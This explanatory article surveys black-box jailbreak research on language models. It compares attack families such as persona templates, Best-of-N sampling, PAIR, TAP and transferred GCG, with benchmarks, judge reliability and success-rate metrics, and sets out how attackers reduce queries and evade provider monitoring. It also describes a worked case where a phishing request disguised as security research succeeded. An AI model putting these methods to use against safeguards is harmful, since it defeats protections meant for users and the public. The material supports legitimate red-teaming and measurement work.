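# Success rate, stealth and query cost in black-box jailbreaking of language models

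## What a black-box jailbreak is and what the attacker gives up

Companies that release large language models train them to refuse certain requests, such as for help with fraud or instructions to build a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer anyway. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, defines it as a direct prompting attack intended to get round restrictions on a model's outputs. "Direct" means that the attacker is the user, rather than someone who has hidden instructions in a document that the model later reads. The attack is black-box when the attacker can send inputs and read the outputs but knows nothing of the model's inner workings. Anyone with an account at a commercial chatbot is in this position. Researchers compare such attacks on how often they succeed, how many queries they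 need and how easily the provider could notice them.

Studies usually state the task as a search problem. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, write it this way: given a target model LLM, a harmful goal G and a function JUDGE that compares a reply with the goal, find a prompt P such that

JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True.

P can be any string of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), of any length. The formula doesn't limit how many prompts the attacker tries first or require P to look like something a person would write, though a study can add either condition. Much of the difficulty comes from JUDGE. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* that a perfect judge would solve the whole problem, presumably because a provider could run it on every reply.

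Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, narrow the setting further to single-turn attacks, where one prompt must succeed without any earlier conversation. They chose this restriction because attacks that work under it still work when the attacker is less constrained.

### Levels of access

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can use them to compute gradients, which estimate how swapping each token in a prompt would change the probability of a desired reply. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model such as Llama, but almost nobody can do it with a closed model outside the company that developed it. Vassilev and colleagues give worst-case testing as the main reason to study white-box attacks.

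At the next lower level of access, the attacker has no weights but can see the probabilities that the model assigned to its output tokens, because the provider's interface returns them. This helps considerably, since the attacker can tell that a small change to the prompt moved the model towards compliance even while the visible reply is still a refusal. The public leaderboard of JailbreakBench gives such attacks their own label. On Llama-2, a 2023 model with strict refusal training, Chao and colleagues recorded 90% success at an average of 25 queries for a random search guided by probabilities. An attack that read only text used 88 queries per request on the same model and succeeded on none. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of probability access, since the search began with a hand-tuned template and a precomputed starting point, and the 25 queries exclude the work that went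 into both.

An attacker who sees only text can learn only from the wording of the replies, and refusals can be very uniform. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that chooses its next strategy based on the last reply. Within 100 target calls, its success rate reached 92.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only 38.5% and 16.0% on OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models. The paper suggests that the gpt-oss models' near-identical refusals gave the attack too little information. This is a plausible guess, and if it is right, uniform refusals are themselves a small defence.

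The least feedback an attacker can work with is a single bit per query. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) considers an attacker who learns only whether a safety classifier flagged an input. Most changes to a flagged prompt leave it flagged, so they look equally useless to the attacker.

Providers partly control how much access an attacker has. Vassilev and colleagues list measures such as withholding probabilities, restricting sampling parameters, capping the number of queries and monitoring accounts, but warn that such limits can also interfere with legitimate uses. A black-box attacker has no gradient to indicate which changes to a prompt might help, so that information has to come from queries, which the provider can count and store.

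### One attempt, from request to verdict

In one attempt recorded in JailbreakBench, the harmful request was for a phishing email that tricks people into giving away their login details. The target model was Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot from 2023. An attacker model, which is a second language model that writes attack prompts, produced a prompt that presented the request as security research. The target model replied with an email that had an urgent subject line. The judge compared this reply with the original request and returned "true".

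The record also lists 30 queries in total, but only 5 up to and including the one that worked. The method runs many conversations in parallel, which probably explains the gap, since the other prompts would have been sent before anyone knew that the fifth had succeeded.

In this method the attacker model uses the full history of earlier attempts to improve its next prompt, while the target model receives each prompt without that history. A provider can remove this advantage with stateful monitoring, which evaluates each query together with earlier ones.

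Judging whether an attack succeeded is the least reliable step. For JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues compared six judges on 300 prompts and replies, 200 of them labelled by three experts who agreed about 95% of the time. The best judge, a Llama-3-70B model with a custom prompt, matched the reference labels in 90.7% of cases, while matching refusal phrases did so in 56.0%. A bad judge can account for most of an attack's reported successes. In a blind human audit of 500 replies, *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that only 14% of the successes one judge reported against a small Qwen model were harmful, compared with 79% for a second judge.

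Attacks make this worse when they use a judge to decide when to stop, because a lenient judge ends the search at the first reply that merely looks compliant. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, therefore uses a quick scorer to guide the attack, then a panel of five models from five companies to review every apparent success. The panel upholds a success only if at least four of the models rate the reply harmful. It upheld 93.8% of the successes for one pairing of attack and target and 15.5% for another, so readers cannot correct single-judge results with a fixed discount.

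### The attack families

The families below differ in what the attacker sends, what comes back that is of any use, and what runs out first.

Fixed-template attacks put the request into a prepared frame, such as a persona for the model to play, an encoding, or a code-completion task, and don't adapt it to the model's replies. Inventing the template takes human labour, but each use then takes only one target call. Templates become less effective over time, some of them much less. Luo and Han tested three well-known persona templates on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, with five target calls per request, and none had a success rate above 1%. The plain harmful requests, sent five times with no disguise, succeeded 7% and 5% of the time, respectively. Templates that hide the request inside another structure did much better in the same tests. The best reached 98% and 60%, though it was allowed 36 calls.

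Repeated sampling, also called Best-of-N, randomly changes the spelling and capitalisation of a request and sends the variants until one succeeds. The only feedback it needs is whether to stop. It uses no attacker model and none of the target's output probabilities, but it may take thousands of calls to the target. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, found that a prompt which had succeeded once produced a harmful reply only about 20% of the time when they sent it again. The method therefore relies more on repeated attempts than on finding a prompt that works reliably, and the random changes widen the range of possible replies.

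In one-shot persuasion, an attacker model rewrites the request using human persuasion techniques, such as an appeal to authority, without any feedback from the target model. The method requires little of the attacker by every measure, but it is weak against most targets. Franco confirmed jailbreaks on 0.42% of 7,826 requests against Anthropic's Fable 5 and 3.00% against Opus 4.8, but on 7.63% against the newer Fable 5.1.

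In LLM-driven refinement, an attacker model revises its prompts using feedback on the target model's replies. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), in which the attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge scores the pair. If the attempt fails, the attacker model receives the prompt, reply and score and tries again. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) presents TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which turns this single chain into a tree. The attacker model writes several variations at once, and an evaluator model discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target. The evaluator then scores the target's replies to the remaining prompts, and the next round starts from the best prompts.

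Mehrotra and colleagues also measured what each part of TAP contributes. Against GPT-4-Turbo, removing the branching cut success from 84% to 48%. Removing the pruning left success within 12 percentage points of the full method but nearly doubled the queries to the target. Both PAIR and TAP make calls to an attacker model and a judge or evaluator as well as to the target.

Token-level search changes the tokens in a prompt without regard to their meaning. The best-known version is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), introduced by Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG appends a run of tokens to the request, uses gradients to shortlist single-token replacements, tests a batch of them and keeps whichever most raises the probability that the reply opens by agreeing. The result usually reads as gibberish. Chao and colleagues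 report that GCG uses around 256,000 queries per request, while PAIR needed a few dozen on most models it could break. Because GCG requires gradients, it is not a black-box attack when run directly on its target.

GCG becomes a black-box attack through transfer. The attacker searches on a local substitute model, where no one monitors the queries, and sends only the finished prompt to the closed model. Local computation limits the search, and the provider sees very little. In 2023 Zou and colleagues reported success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way, but only 2.1% on Claude. They thought the GPT models might be unusually exposed because Vicuna, one of their substitutes, had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Later success rates were lower. A year later, JailbreakBench, which used harder requests and a stricter judge, reported 4% for GCG on GPT-4. In Luo and Han's 2026 tests,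 GCG reached 15% on GPT-4o and 2% on Claude Sonnet 4 with 15 target calls. The undisguised request again did better than GCG on the Claude model.

### The requests that studies share

Success rates from different studies are hard to compare unless the studies use the same requests, and before 2024 most did not. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers. They also found that the maximum length of the target model's reply, which nobody had standardised, could change the measured success rate by up to 30%.

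HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours, written with the usage policies of four AI companies as a guide. Of these, 110 involve images. The other 400 are text behaviours: 200 "standard" requests that stand on their own, 100 that ask for copyrighted text and 100 that come with a passage of context. The contextual requests test for harm beyond what a search engine already makes possible. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 of the 510 for development and forbid tuning on the rest. Later jailbreak studies mostly use the standard requests. He and colleagues use all 200, and Hughes and colleagues use 159 from the test portion.

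JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 harmful requests in ten categories. About 55% are new, 18% come from an older set called AdvBench, and 27% come from HarmBench and a related competition, so the two benchmarks are not independent. Each harmful request is paired with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, a request to plan a fake charity is paired with a request to describe businesses that have misused donations. The harmless requests help identify models that resist attacks by refusing anything close to a harmful topic. Llama-2 refused more than 60% of them, so its excellent record against attacks may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse.

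In a set of 100 requests, each request changes the success rate by one percentage point, so small gaps between attacks deserve little weight. Neither benchmark covers everything. Franco's 7,826 requests form a separate collection, and rates measured on it are not directly comparable with rates measured on these two.

### Success, cost and stealth

The basic measure of success is ASR@B, the share of harmful requests that an attack gets the target to answer within B target calls. Cost covers target calls and attacker calls, and in some studies also computation or money. Stealth depends on both the individual prompts and the series of queries. A single prompt can be detected because it reads oddly or its purpose is obvious, and a series of queries can reveal the attacker even when no single prompt would.

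More attempts raise the success rate but leave a longer record of queries. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, Hughes and colleagues had a success rate of 41% with 100 random variants per request and 78% with 10,000, so a hundred times the traffic less than doubled the success rate. Providers look for this kind of traffic, and He and colleagues note that repeated adversarial queries expose an attacker to rate limits, abuse detection and account suspension.

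Disguising a request can make it conspicuous. A request in Morse code contains no word that a keyword filter would catch, but few honest users write to chatbots in Morse code. Boreiko and colleagues measured this oddness with perplexity, which expresses how improbable a text is under a language model. Against Llama-2-7B, the most effective attacks tended to have far higher perplexity than real text, and many of their word combinations were rare or absent in ordinary writing.

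An attacker can also make fewer calls to the target model by making more calls to an attacker model. ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites a request and nests it in a scenario, averaged 3.9 target calls per request across the five models on which He and colleagues first compared it with other attacks. It checks each rewrite before sending it to the target and rewrites again if the check fails. In a second comparison, on five models that included GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it averaged about 19 attacker calls per request under a cap of 20 target calls. In Franco's study, the attacker models were open-weight and ran on local hardware. An attacker who works this way leaves no record of the rewriting in the provider's logs.

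## Success rate at a stated budget

An attack's success rate depends on how many calls the attacker may make and on what the study counts as a success. When He and colleagues ran TAP and repeated sampling against the same small Llama model, TAP had the higher success rate at 5 target calls per request but the lower one at 100.

### Counting calls

He and colleagues give the definitions that this comparison needs. For request i out of n, let sᵢ(B) be 1 if the judge accepts any of the first B replies and 0 otherwise. Then

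ASR@B = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ(B).

Plotting the attack success rate (ASR) at every budget from 1 to B gives the ASR-budget curve. The curve never falls, because a request that succeeds within 5 calls has also succeeded within 6.

For average target calls, let cᵢ(B) be the call at which request i first succeeds, or B if it never does:

ATC_B = (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢ(B).

Each reply that the target generates independently counts as one call, including refusals, replies that the provider blocks, and replies that an attack collects while warming up. Ten replies returned in one batch count as ten calls; otherwise an attack could seem to use a tenth as many calls just by requesting them together. The search stops at the first success, and calls to the attacker model or the judge are counted separately.

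Suppose a study tests ten requests. Eight first succeed at calls 1, 1, 2, 4, 4, 9, 15 and 40, and two never succeed.

| Budget B | Requests that succeed | ASR@B | Average target calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 3.7 |
| 20 | 7 | 70% | 9.6 |
| 100 | 8 | 80% | 27.6 |

At a budget of 100, the eight successes use 76 calls in total and the two failures use 200, so the failures account for most of the average of 27.6 calls per request. A study that averaged over successes alone would report 9.5 calls, about a third as many. The average number of target calls across all requests also equals the area above the budget curve, which is the sum of 1 − ASR@b for b from 0 to B − 1, with ASR@0 set to zero. A reader can therefore compute the average from the whole curve but can't recover the curve from the average.

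Fixed-template attacks need a special rule because they can run out of new prompts before they use up the query budget. He et al. set the target to always give its most probable reply, so an attack with eight templates has nothing new to try after eight calls, and they report its success rate at that point. Luo and Han sample the target's replies at random and send each template repeatedly. Their best template attack reached a 60% success rate against Claude Sonnet 4, but much of that came from repetition, since trying each of its three templates once gave only 16%.

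### Dividing by requests or by attempts

ASR@B divides by the number of requests. Some studies divide by the number of attempts instead, which gives the success rate of a typical attempt. The two rates can differ greatly. When Luo and Han sent undisguised requests to Vicuna, about 30% to 33% of attempts succeeded whatever the budget, but the share of requests with at least one success rose from 58% with 5 calls to 83% with 15, 94% with 36 and 98% with 80.

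The success rate per attempt and the share of requests broken within a budget cannot be calculated from each other without knowing how the successes are spread across requests. On Claude Sonnet 4, between 3% and 4% of plain attempts succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, 80 attempts per request would break more than 90% of requests. The actual figure was 9%, so the successes must have been concentrated on a few requests that the model answered fairly often.

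The per-attempt success rate can give a provider false reassurance. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two defences on Gemma-2-9B. Under SAGE, which has the target assess each request before answering it, 99.8% of individual attempts failed. Under a separate classifier that screens requests, 95.6% failed, so attempts succeeded about twenty times as often as under SAGE. With 100 attempts per request, however, the attacker succeeded on 12 of 100 requests under SAGE and 10 under the classifier. A gap of two requests is too small to rank the defences, but SAGE's large per-attempt advantage had clearly disappeared.

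Success rates are also ambiguous for attacks that use several templates. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers use "Top-1" both for the share of requests on which at least one template succeeds and for the success rate of the single best template. If two templates each succeed on a different half of the requests, the first figure is 100% and the second is 50%.

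### Estimating success from stored replies

A study of repeated sampling can keep going after the first success, store all the replies and then work out the success rate for any smaller budget. Suppose it stores M replies to each request in a set R, and the judge accepts k_r of the replies to request r. Zhang and colleagues give the exact chance that a random subset of N replies contains at least one success, averaged over the requests:

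ASR(N) = (1/|R|) Σ_r [1 − C(M − k_r, N) / C(M, N)].

C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N replies from M, so the fraction is the share of subsets that contain only failures. If there are fewer than N failures, no such subset exists and the bracket equals 1. With 10 stored replies, 2 of them harmful, there are 120 ways to choose 3. 56 of these contain no harmful reply, so the chance of at least one success is 64/120, or 53%.

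This estimate uses all the replies and doesn't depend on the order in which the successes arrived. It doesn't suit attacks that revise their prompts, because later attempts depend on earlier ones, so the attacker could not have made a random subset of them on its own.

Even for repeated sampling, the stored replies have to come from attempts that differ. Zhang and colleagues found that some of theirs did not. One of their attacks put each request into a fixed code template, so the prompt was identical every time, and they had set the target to always choose its most probable next token. The hundred replies to a request were in effect one reply, with small differences caused by numerical noise in the serving software. The formula was still correct for the stored replies, but it no longer described an attacker who makes 100 attempts. With exact copies, k_r is either 0 or M, so the formula gives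 the same answer for every N, as if further attempts were useless.

Each reply looked normal on its own, so reading them would not have exposed the fault. Zhang and colleagues recommend counting the distinct replies to each request, dividing by N and taking the median across requests. A value close to 1 is a good sign. After they switched the target to random sampling and reran the experiments, their main results scored between 0.97 and 1.00. A low value is a reason to look closer but doesn't prove a fault, since a filter that blocks every attempt returns the same refusal each time.

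The check probably also misses some near-copies. Chouldechova and colleagues ran a Llama model with settings that should have produced identical output, and got two replies that differed by a few words. Under exact matching, those would count as two separate attempts.

Low success rates also make the number of requests broken at least once depend largely on chance. When Zhang and colleagues repeated one experiment on Gemma with a new random seed and different hardware, the success rate per attempt barely changed, from 0.22% to 0.20%, but the number of requests broken fell from 15 to 8. About 20 successes among 10,000 replies can be spread over many requests or concentrated on a few.

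### What the judge accepts

Zhang and colleagues also had two judges score the same 310,000 replies. One was a language model that applied HarmBench's test of whether the reply carries out the harmful task. The other was WildGuard, a harmful-content classifier that often flagged replies that merely repeated the request. The judges agreed on 87.6% of replies. In the worst case, the HarmBench judge accepted 1.9% of replies as successes and WildGuard accepted 18.2%. Over 100 attempts per request, those rates meant that 41% of requests were broken according to the HarmBench judge and 99% according to WildGuard.

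The gap widens because a single wrong verdict makes a failed request count as a success. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, it will find at least one "success" in 63% of batches of 100 harmless replies. A judge that is accurate enough for single attempts may therefore be too error-prone for large budgets.

Judges can also use different thresholds for success. Zhang and colleagues graded successes on three levels, reserving the top level for replies with operationally useful specifics. With 100 attempts per request, their code-template attack succeeded on 67 of 100 requests against Llama-3.1-8B defended by SAGE, but only 24 of those produced a top-level reply. On Gemma-2-9B, it succeeded on 15 requests, and only 1 produced a top-level reply.

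A harmfulness score keeps some of this information. The best-known is StrongREJECT, from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). A language model decides whether the target refused, then rates the reply from 1 to 5 for how convincing it is and from 1 to 5 for how specific. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combines them like this:

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2.

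Refusal is 1 if the target refused and 0 if it did not, so any refusal scores zero. A reply rated 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.875. A compliant but vague reply gets a low score, though a yes-or-no judge might count it as a full success. The score doesn't measure accuracy. The version of the judge's instructions in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) has the judge mention errors in its written reasoning but not rate them, so a detailed and confident wrong answer could score well.

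*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that StrongREJECT performed consistently on both datasets tested, and attributes this to StrongREJECT treating refusal and quality separately. HarmBench's classifier remained competitive, so a yes-or-no judge trained on suitable human labels can also work.

He and colleagues average the StrongREJECT score over all requests, using the first successful reply, or the last reply if the attack failed. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a budget of 20 calls, TAP had a success rate of 43% and an average score of 0.584. Even with a perfect score of 1 each, the successes would have contributed only 0.43 to that average, so the rest must have come from replies that counted as failures. GPT-4o graded replies for both measures, but a reply counted as a success only if it got the top mark on a five-point scale. Many replies that missed that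 mark were evidently still of some use to an attacker.

### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a measured success rate as an estimate of the underlying probability that a request from some population succeeds, given stated attack conditions and a stated definition of harm. They set two conditions for comparing such rates. The first, "conceptual coherence", requires that it make sense to compare the two underlying probabilities. The second, "measurement validity", requires that the experiments actually measure those probabilities. They liken a breach of the first condition to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

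They found such a breach in a well-known jailbreak paper. Huang and colleagues reported 89% success on Llama-2-13B for their own method, which varies the target's sampling settings, and 31% for GCG. For their own method, they generated 392 replies per request and judged only the one a scoring model picked as most promising, while for GCG they generated a single reply. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two figures don't show which method is better.

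Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition alone by sending each of 160 undisguised requests to Llama-2-7B 50 times, with the randomness of its replies turned up. 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Chu and colleagues had earlier compared 17 jailbreaks on the same requests and model, with about 50 attempts per request. Their best attack reached 88% and most of the others were below 60%, though they used a different judge. Their baseline for undisguised requests was 31%, but it came from one reply per request. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that a new attack scored on its best of K attempts should have to beat K repetitions of the undisguised request.

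Part of the problem was that some of the 160 requests merely asked about things like using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten political requests would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven and not at all in two. Requests like these raise every success rate in the comparison, presumably including the 83%.

Judges can break the second condition even when both experiments use the same one. Let α be the true success probability, TPR the share of real successes that the judge accepts and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. For a single attempt per request, the expected result is

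E[ASR] = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Two models with the same true success rate can seem to differ in safety because the judge makes different mistakes on each. For example, the true rate could be 50% on both models, and the judge could be right 80% of the time on each. If the judge accepts 90% of real successes and 30% of failures on one model, the measured rate is 60%. If it accepts 76% of real successes and 16% of failures on the other, the measured rate is 46%.

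Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real example, an attack that scored 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet under a ChatGPT judge. They also suspect that the judge contributed to HarmBench's finding that reply length affects success rates, since extra text at the end of a harmful reply should rarely make it harmless.

Luo and Han cite this argument, and their CASCADE study is a good test of how far equal budgets can answer it. They fixed a budget for each group of attacks: 5 calls for persona and output-style templates, 15 for transferred prompts, 36 for templates that disguise the request and 80 for LLM-driven attacks. This equalizes the number of attempts within each group, though an attack with more variants repeats each one fewer times. They also ran the plain request at every budget, the baseline that Chouldechova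 and colleagues asked for. On Vicuna, 80 plain attempts succeeded on 98% of requests, more than any of the four LLM-driven attacks. On GPT-4o, the plain request succeeded on only 11% and ReNeLLM on 87%, so there the attack itself raised the success rate.

Comparisons between groups are harder because the budgets differ. They still hold when the method with the smaller budget has the higher success rate, since extra calls cannot lower a success rate. On GPT-4o, for example, the best disguise template reached 98% with a budget of 36 calls, ahead of ReNeLLM with 80. But on Claude Sonnet 4, an output-style template reached 8% with 5 calls and ReNeLLM reached 12% with 80, so these results don't show which is stronger.

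CASCADE is weaker on measurement validity. Luo and Han labelled 500 replies by hand and found that their judge agreed with them on 82% of replies from undefended models and 90% from defended ones. Some of the apparent effect of a defence could therefore come from a change in the judge's errors. The gap between the two agreement rates may be partly an artefact, because the sample deliberately included runs with doubtful automatic labels, and these seem to have been undefended. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy for each target model or attack, but Luo and Han don't. They also treat every request in the benchmark as harmful, on the grounds that they are measuring only relative strength.

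*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) objects that Chouldechova and colleagues never quantify the gap in the evidence or identify where more data would close it. More data would reduce sampling error, which is about 6 percentage points either way with 100 requests and a success rate near 10%. ReNeLLM's 12% on Claude Sonnet 4 is therefore not distinguishable from the 9% that the plain request reached with the same 80 calls. A larger set of requests could settle that comparison, provided the judge makes the same mistakes on both kinds of reply.

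## How success grows with repeated attempts

Repeated sampling is the simplest case for studying how success depends on the number of attempts, because the attacker only draws another random variant each time and learns nothing from earlier attempts. A provider might test a few hundred attempts per request, while an attacker may make many thousands, so how far the provider can trust its test depends on how the success rate grows with more attempts.

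### Best-of-N results from 2024

Hughes and colleagues sent up to 10,000 random variants of each of 159 HarmBench requests to eight models. Each variant took one call to the target model, so the number of variants, N, is also the query budget. They read every reply that the judge flagged and counted it as a success if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete. All eight models answered at least half of the requests. GPT-4o answered 89%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 78% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered one of the 159 requests when each was sent once, unmodified, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none.

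Many of these successes came early. On the Claude and GPT models, 53% to 71% of the requests that succeeded within 10,000 calls had done so by the hundredth, compared with 22% to 30% on the Gemini models.

The random changes contributed much more than repetition alone. At 500 calls on the strongest model from each of three companies, the variants succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as the unmodified text. Making the target always choose its most probable next token lowered the attack's success rate by only 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus, but by 27.7 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The attempts still have to vary, because Zhang and colleagues found that a Best-of-N figure means little if they are copies of each other.

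Hughes and colleagues then fitted a formula to the growth:

−log ASR = aN^(−b).

Here log is the natural logarithm, a sets the starting level and b sets how quickly the success rate rises with more attempts. With logarithmic scales on both axes, −log ASR against N is a straight line with slope −b. Success rates against Claude 3.5 Sonnet of 41% at 100 calls and 78% at 10,000 imply a b of about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in calls cuts −log ASR nearly in half. If the line continued, the success rate would be about 88% at 100,000 calls.

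To test the formula's forecasts, Hughes and colleagues fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate at 10,000. The predictions for text attacks were off by 4.4 percentage points on average, and they were consistently too low for models whose final success rate was high. GPT-4o's success rate rose slightly faster than the formula predicted. The curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flattened at large N, which the researchers attribute to their grading. The search stopped whenever the judge wrongly accepted a reply, and human reviewers later marked that request as a failure without resuming the attack.

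### Why the curve bends

If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially as N grows. If every request had the same p, the overall success rate would quickly approach 100%. The 41% success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 100 attempts would imply a p of about 0.5% and a success rate of 99.5% at 1,000 attempts. The measured rate was only 78% at 10,000 attempts.

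The growth is slower because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of them have a 10% chance of success per attempt and half have a 0.1% chance. The overall success rate is 33% after 10 attempts, 55% after 100 and 82% after 1,000. Almost all the easy requests have succeeded by the hundredth attempt, so further growth comes from the hard ones. With many levels of difficulty instead of two, each tenfold increase in N adds successes from a harder group of requests, and the curve bends smoothly.

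Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this with the data from Hughes and colleagues. On each individual request, −log of the success rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while for the average over requests it usually followed a power law. They also proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of requests with single-attempt success chance p is proportional to p^(b−1) as p approaches zero, so easy requests don't affect b. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds.

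This explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the 2024 data, with success growing faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that every request to that model succeeded at least once within the budget. No group of very hard requests slowed the average down.

The number of attempts needed also seems to depend partly on the request itself. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many attempts each one took, and the rankings for different models usually correlated at 0.6 to 0.8.

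### Forecasting from a hundred attempts

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this explanation into a forecasting method called SABER. They assume that the single-attempt chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with density proportional to

p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1).

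Two positive numbers, α and β, set the shape of the beta distribution. A small α puts many requests' chances of success close to 0, and a small β puts many close to 1. The average chance, α/(α+β), is the success rate with one attempt.

The expected share of requests that survive N attempts is the average of (1 − p)^N over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N just replaces β with β + N, so the integral has an exact answer:

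1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β+N) / Γ(α+β+N)].

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractional numbers, so that Γ(5) = 4! = 24. For large N the second bracket is close to N^(−α), which gives

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] N^(−α).

The factor in front of N^(−α) is constant, so α alone determines how quickly the remaining failures disappear. When the success rate is near 100%, −log ASR is almost equal to 1 − ASR, so this is Hughes and colleagues' formula with b = α and a = Γ(α+β)/Γ(β). For the values of α and β that Feng and colleagues usually found, the approximation is within about one percentage point from N = 20 onwards, but it can be very inaccurate at smaller N.

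In the exact version, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after j failures on a randomly chosen request is α/(α+β+j). With α = 0.4 and β = 4, this chance is 9.1% on the first attempt and 0.4% on the hundredth. It falls because a request is probably a hard one if it remains unbroken after 99 failures, not because the attack has become weaker.

To estimate α and β, SABER makes n attempts on each request, counts the successes and finds the values that make those counts most likely. The anchored version of the estimator then uses only α and the success rate observed at n:

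ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

If 26% of requests still fail after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, then about 40% of those, or 10.4% of all requests, should still fail after 1,000. Anchoring the estimate to the failure rate at 100 attempts removes β from the formula and partly corrects for a Beta curve that doesn't quite fit.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the same 159 HarmBench requests. They made 10,000 attempts per request for each of the twelve combinations of three attacks, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. They then drew 100 attempts per request and used them to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. SABER's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the twelve errors in its results table average 1.66.

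The baseline treats each request's observed success rate as its true chance of success. It therefore predicts that a request that failed 100 times out of 100 will never succeed, which makes its overall forecast too low. Random text variants against GPT-4.1-mini succeeded on 92.6% of requests at 1,000 attempts, according to HarmBench's classifier. The baseline predicted 77.2% and SABER 89.4%. SABER also tends to underestimate success, which is the more dangerous error for a provider.

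Nine of the twelve combinations passed a statistical check of the Beta assumption. The other three had borderline results or too many requests with success probabilities near 0 or 1. One of them had the largest forecast error, 6.05 points, but the forecasts for the other two were within 2.3 points.

When the total number of attempts is fixed, testing more requests can give a more precise estimate than testing each request more often. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with 10 attempts on each of 1,000 requests. Existing sets often have too few requests to do this. In Feng and colleagues' real data, cutting the set from 159 requests to 40 raised the average error from 1.7 points to 2.9.

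Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, had already recommended fitting a Beta distribution to the success counts. They object to fitting a straight line to the observed success rates for two main reasons. First, ordinary regression assumes that the data points are independent and equally precise, but success rates at different budgets come from the same attempts and differ in precision. Second, a line fitted at small budgets can capture a term that fades at larger ones. If the failure rate is the sum of a large term that shrinks quickly and a small one that shrinks slowly, a short test mostly measures the first, but the second determines the failure rate at large budgets.

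Kazdan and colleagues report that regression often predicted success rates above 100%. The equation they give makes the success rate itself a power of the number of attempts, so it can exceed 100%. This criticism doesn't apply to the 2024 formula of Hughes and colleagues, in which aN^(−b) is always positive, so the predicted rate stays below 100%.

Both Beta methods assume that every attempt on a request has the same chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues note that the methods therefore don't cover attacks such as PAIR that revise their prompts after each reply.

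### How two attacks change places

An attack with a higher success rate on the first attempt can fall behind later if its chances are more unevenly spread. Take two invented attacks on the same target model. Attack A has chances that follow Beta(0.4, 4), and attack B has chances that follow Beta(0.1, 0.4). The exact formula gives these success rates:

| Attempts per request | Attack A | Attack B |
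|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 20% |
| 10 | 41% | 36% |
| 100 | 74% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 60% |

B succeeds more than twice as often as A with a single attempt, but A overtakes it at the seventh because B has almost no chance on many more of the requests. About 42% of requests have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding under B, compared with 12% under A. B succeeds on some requests almost immediately, but further attempts add few successes on the rest.

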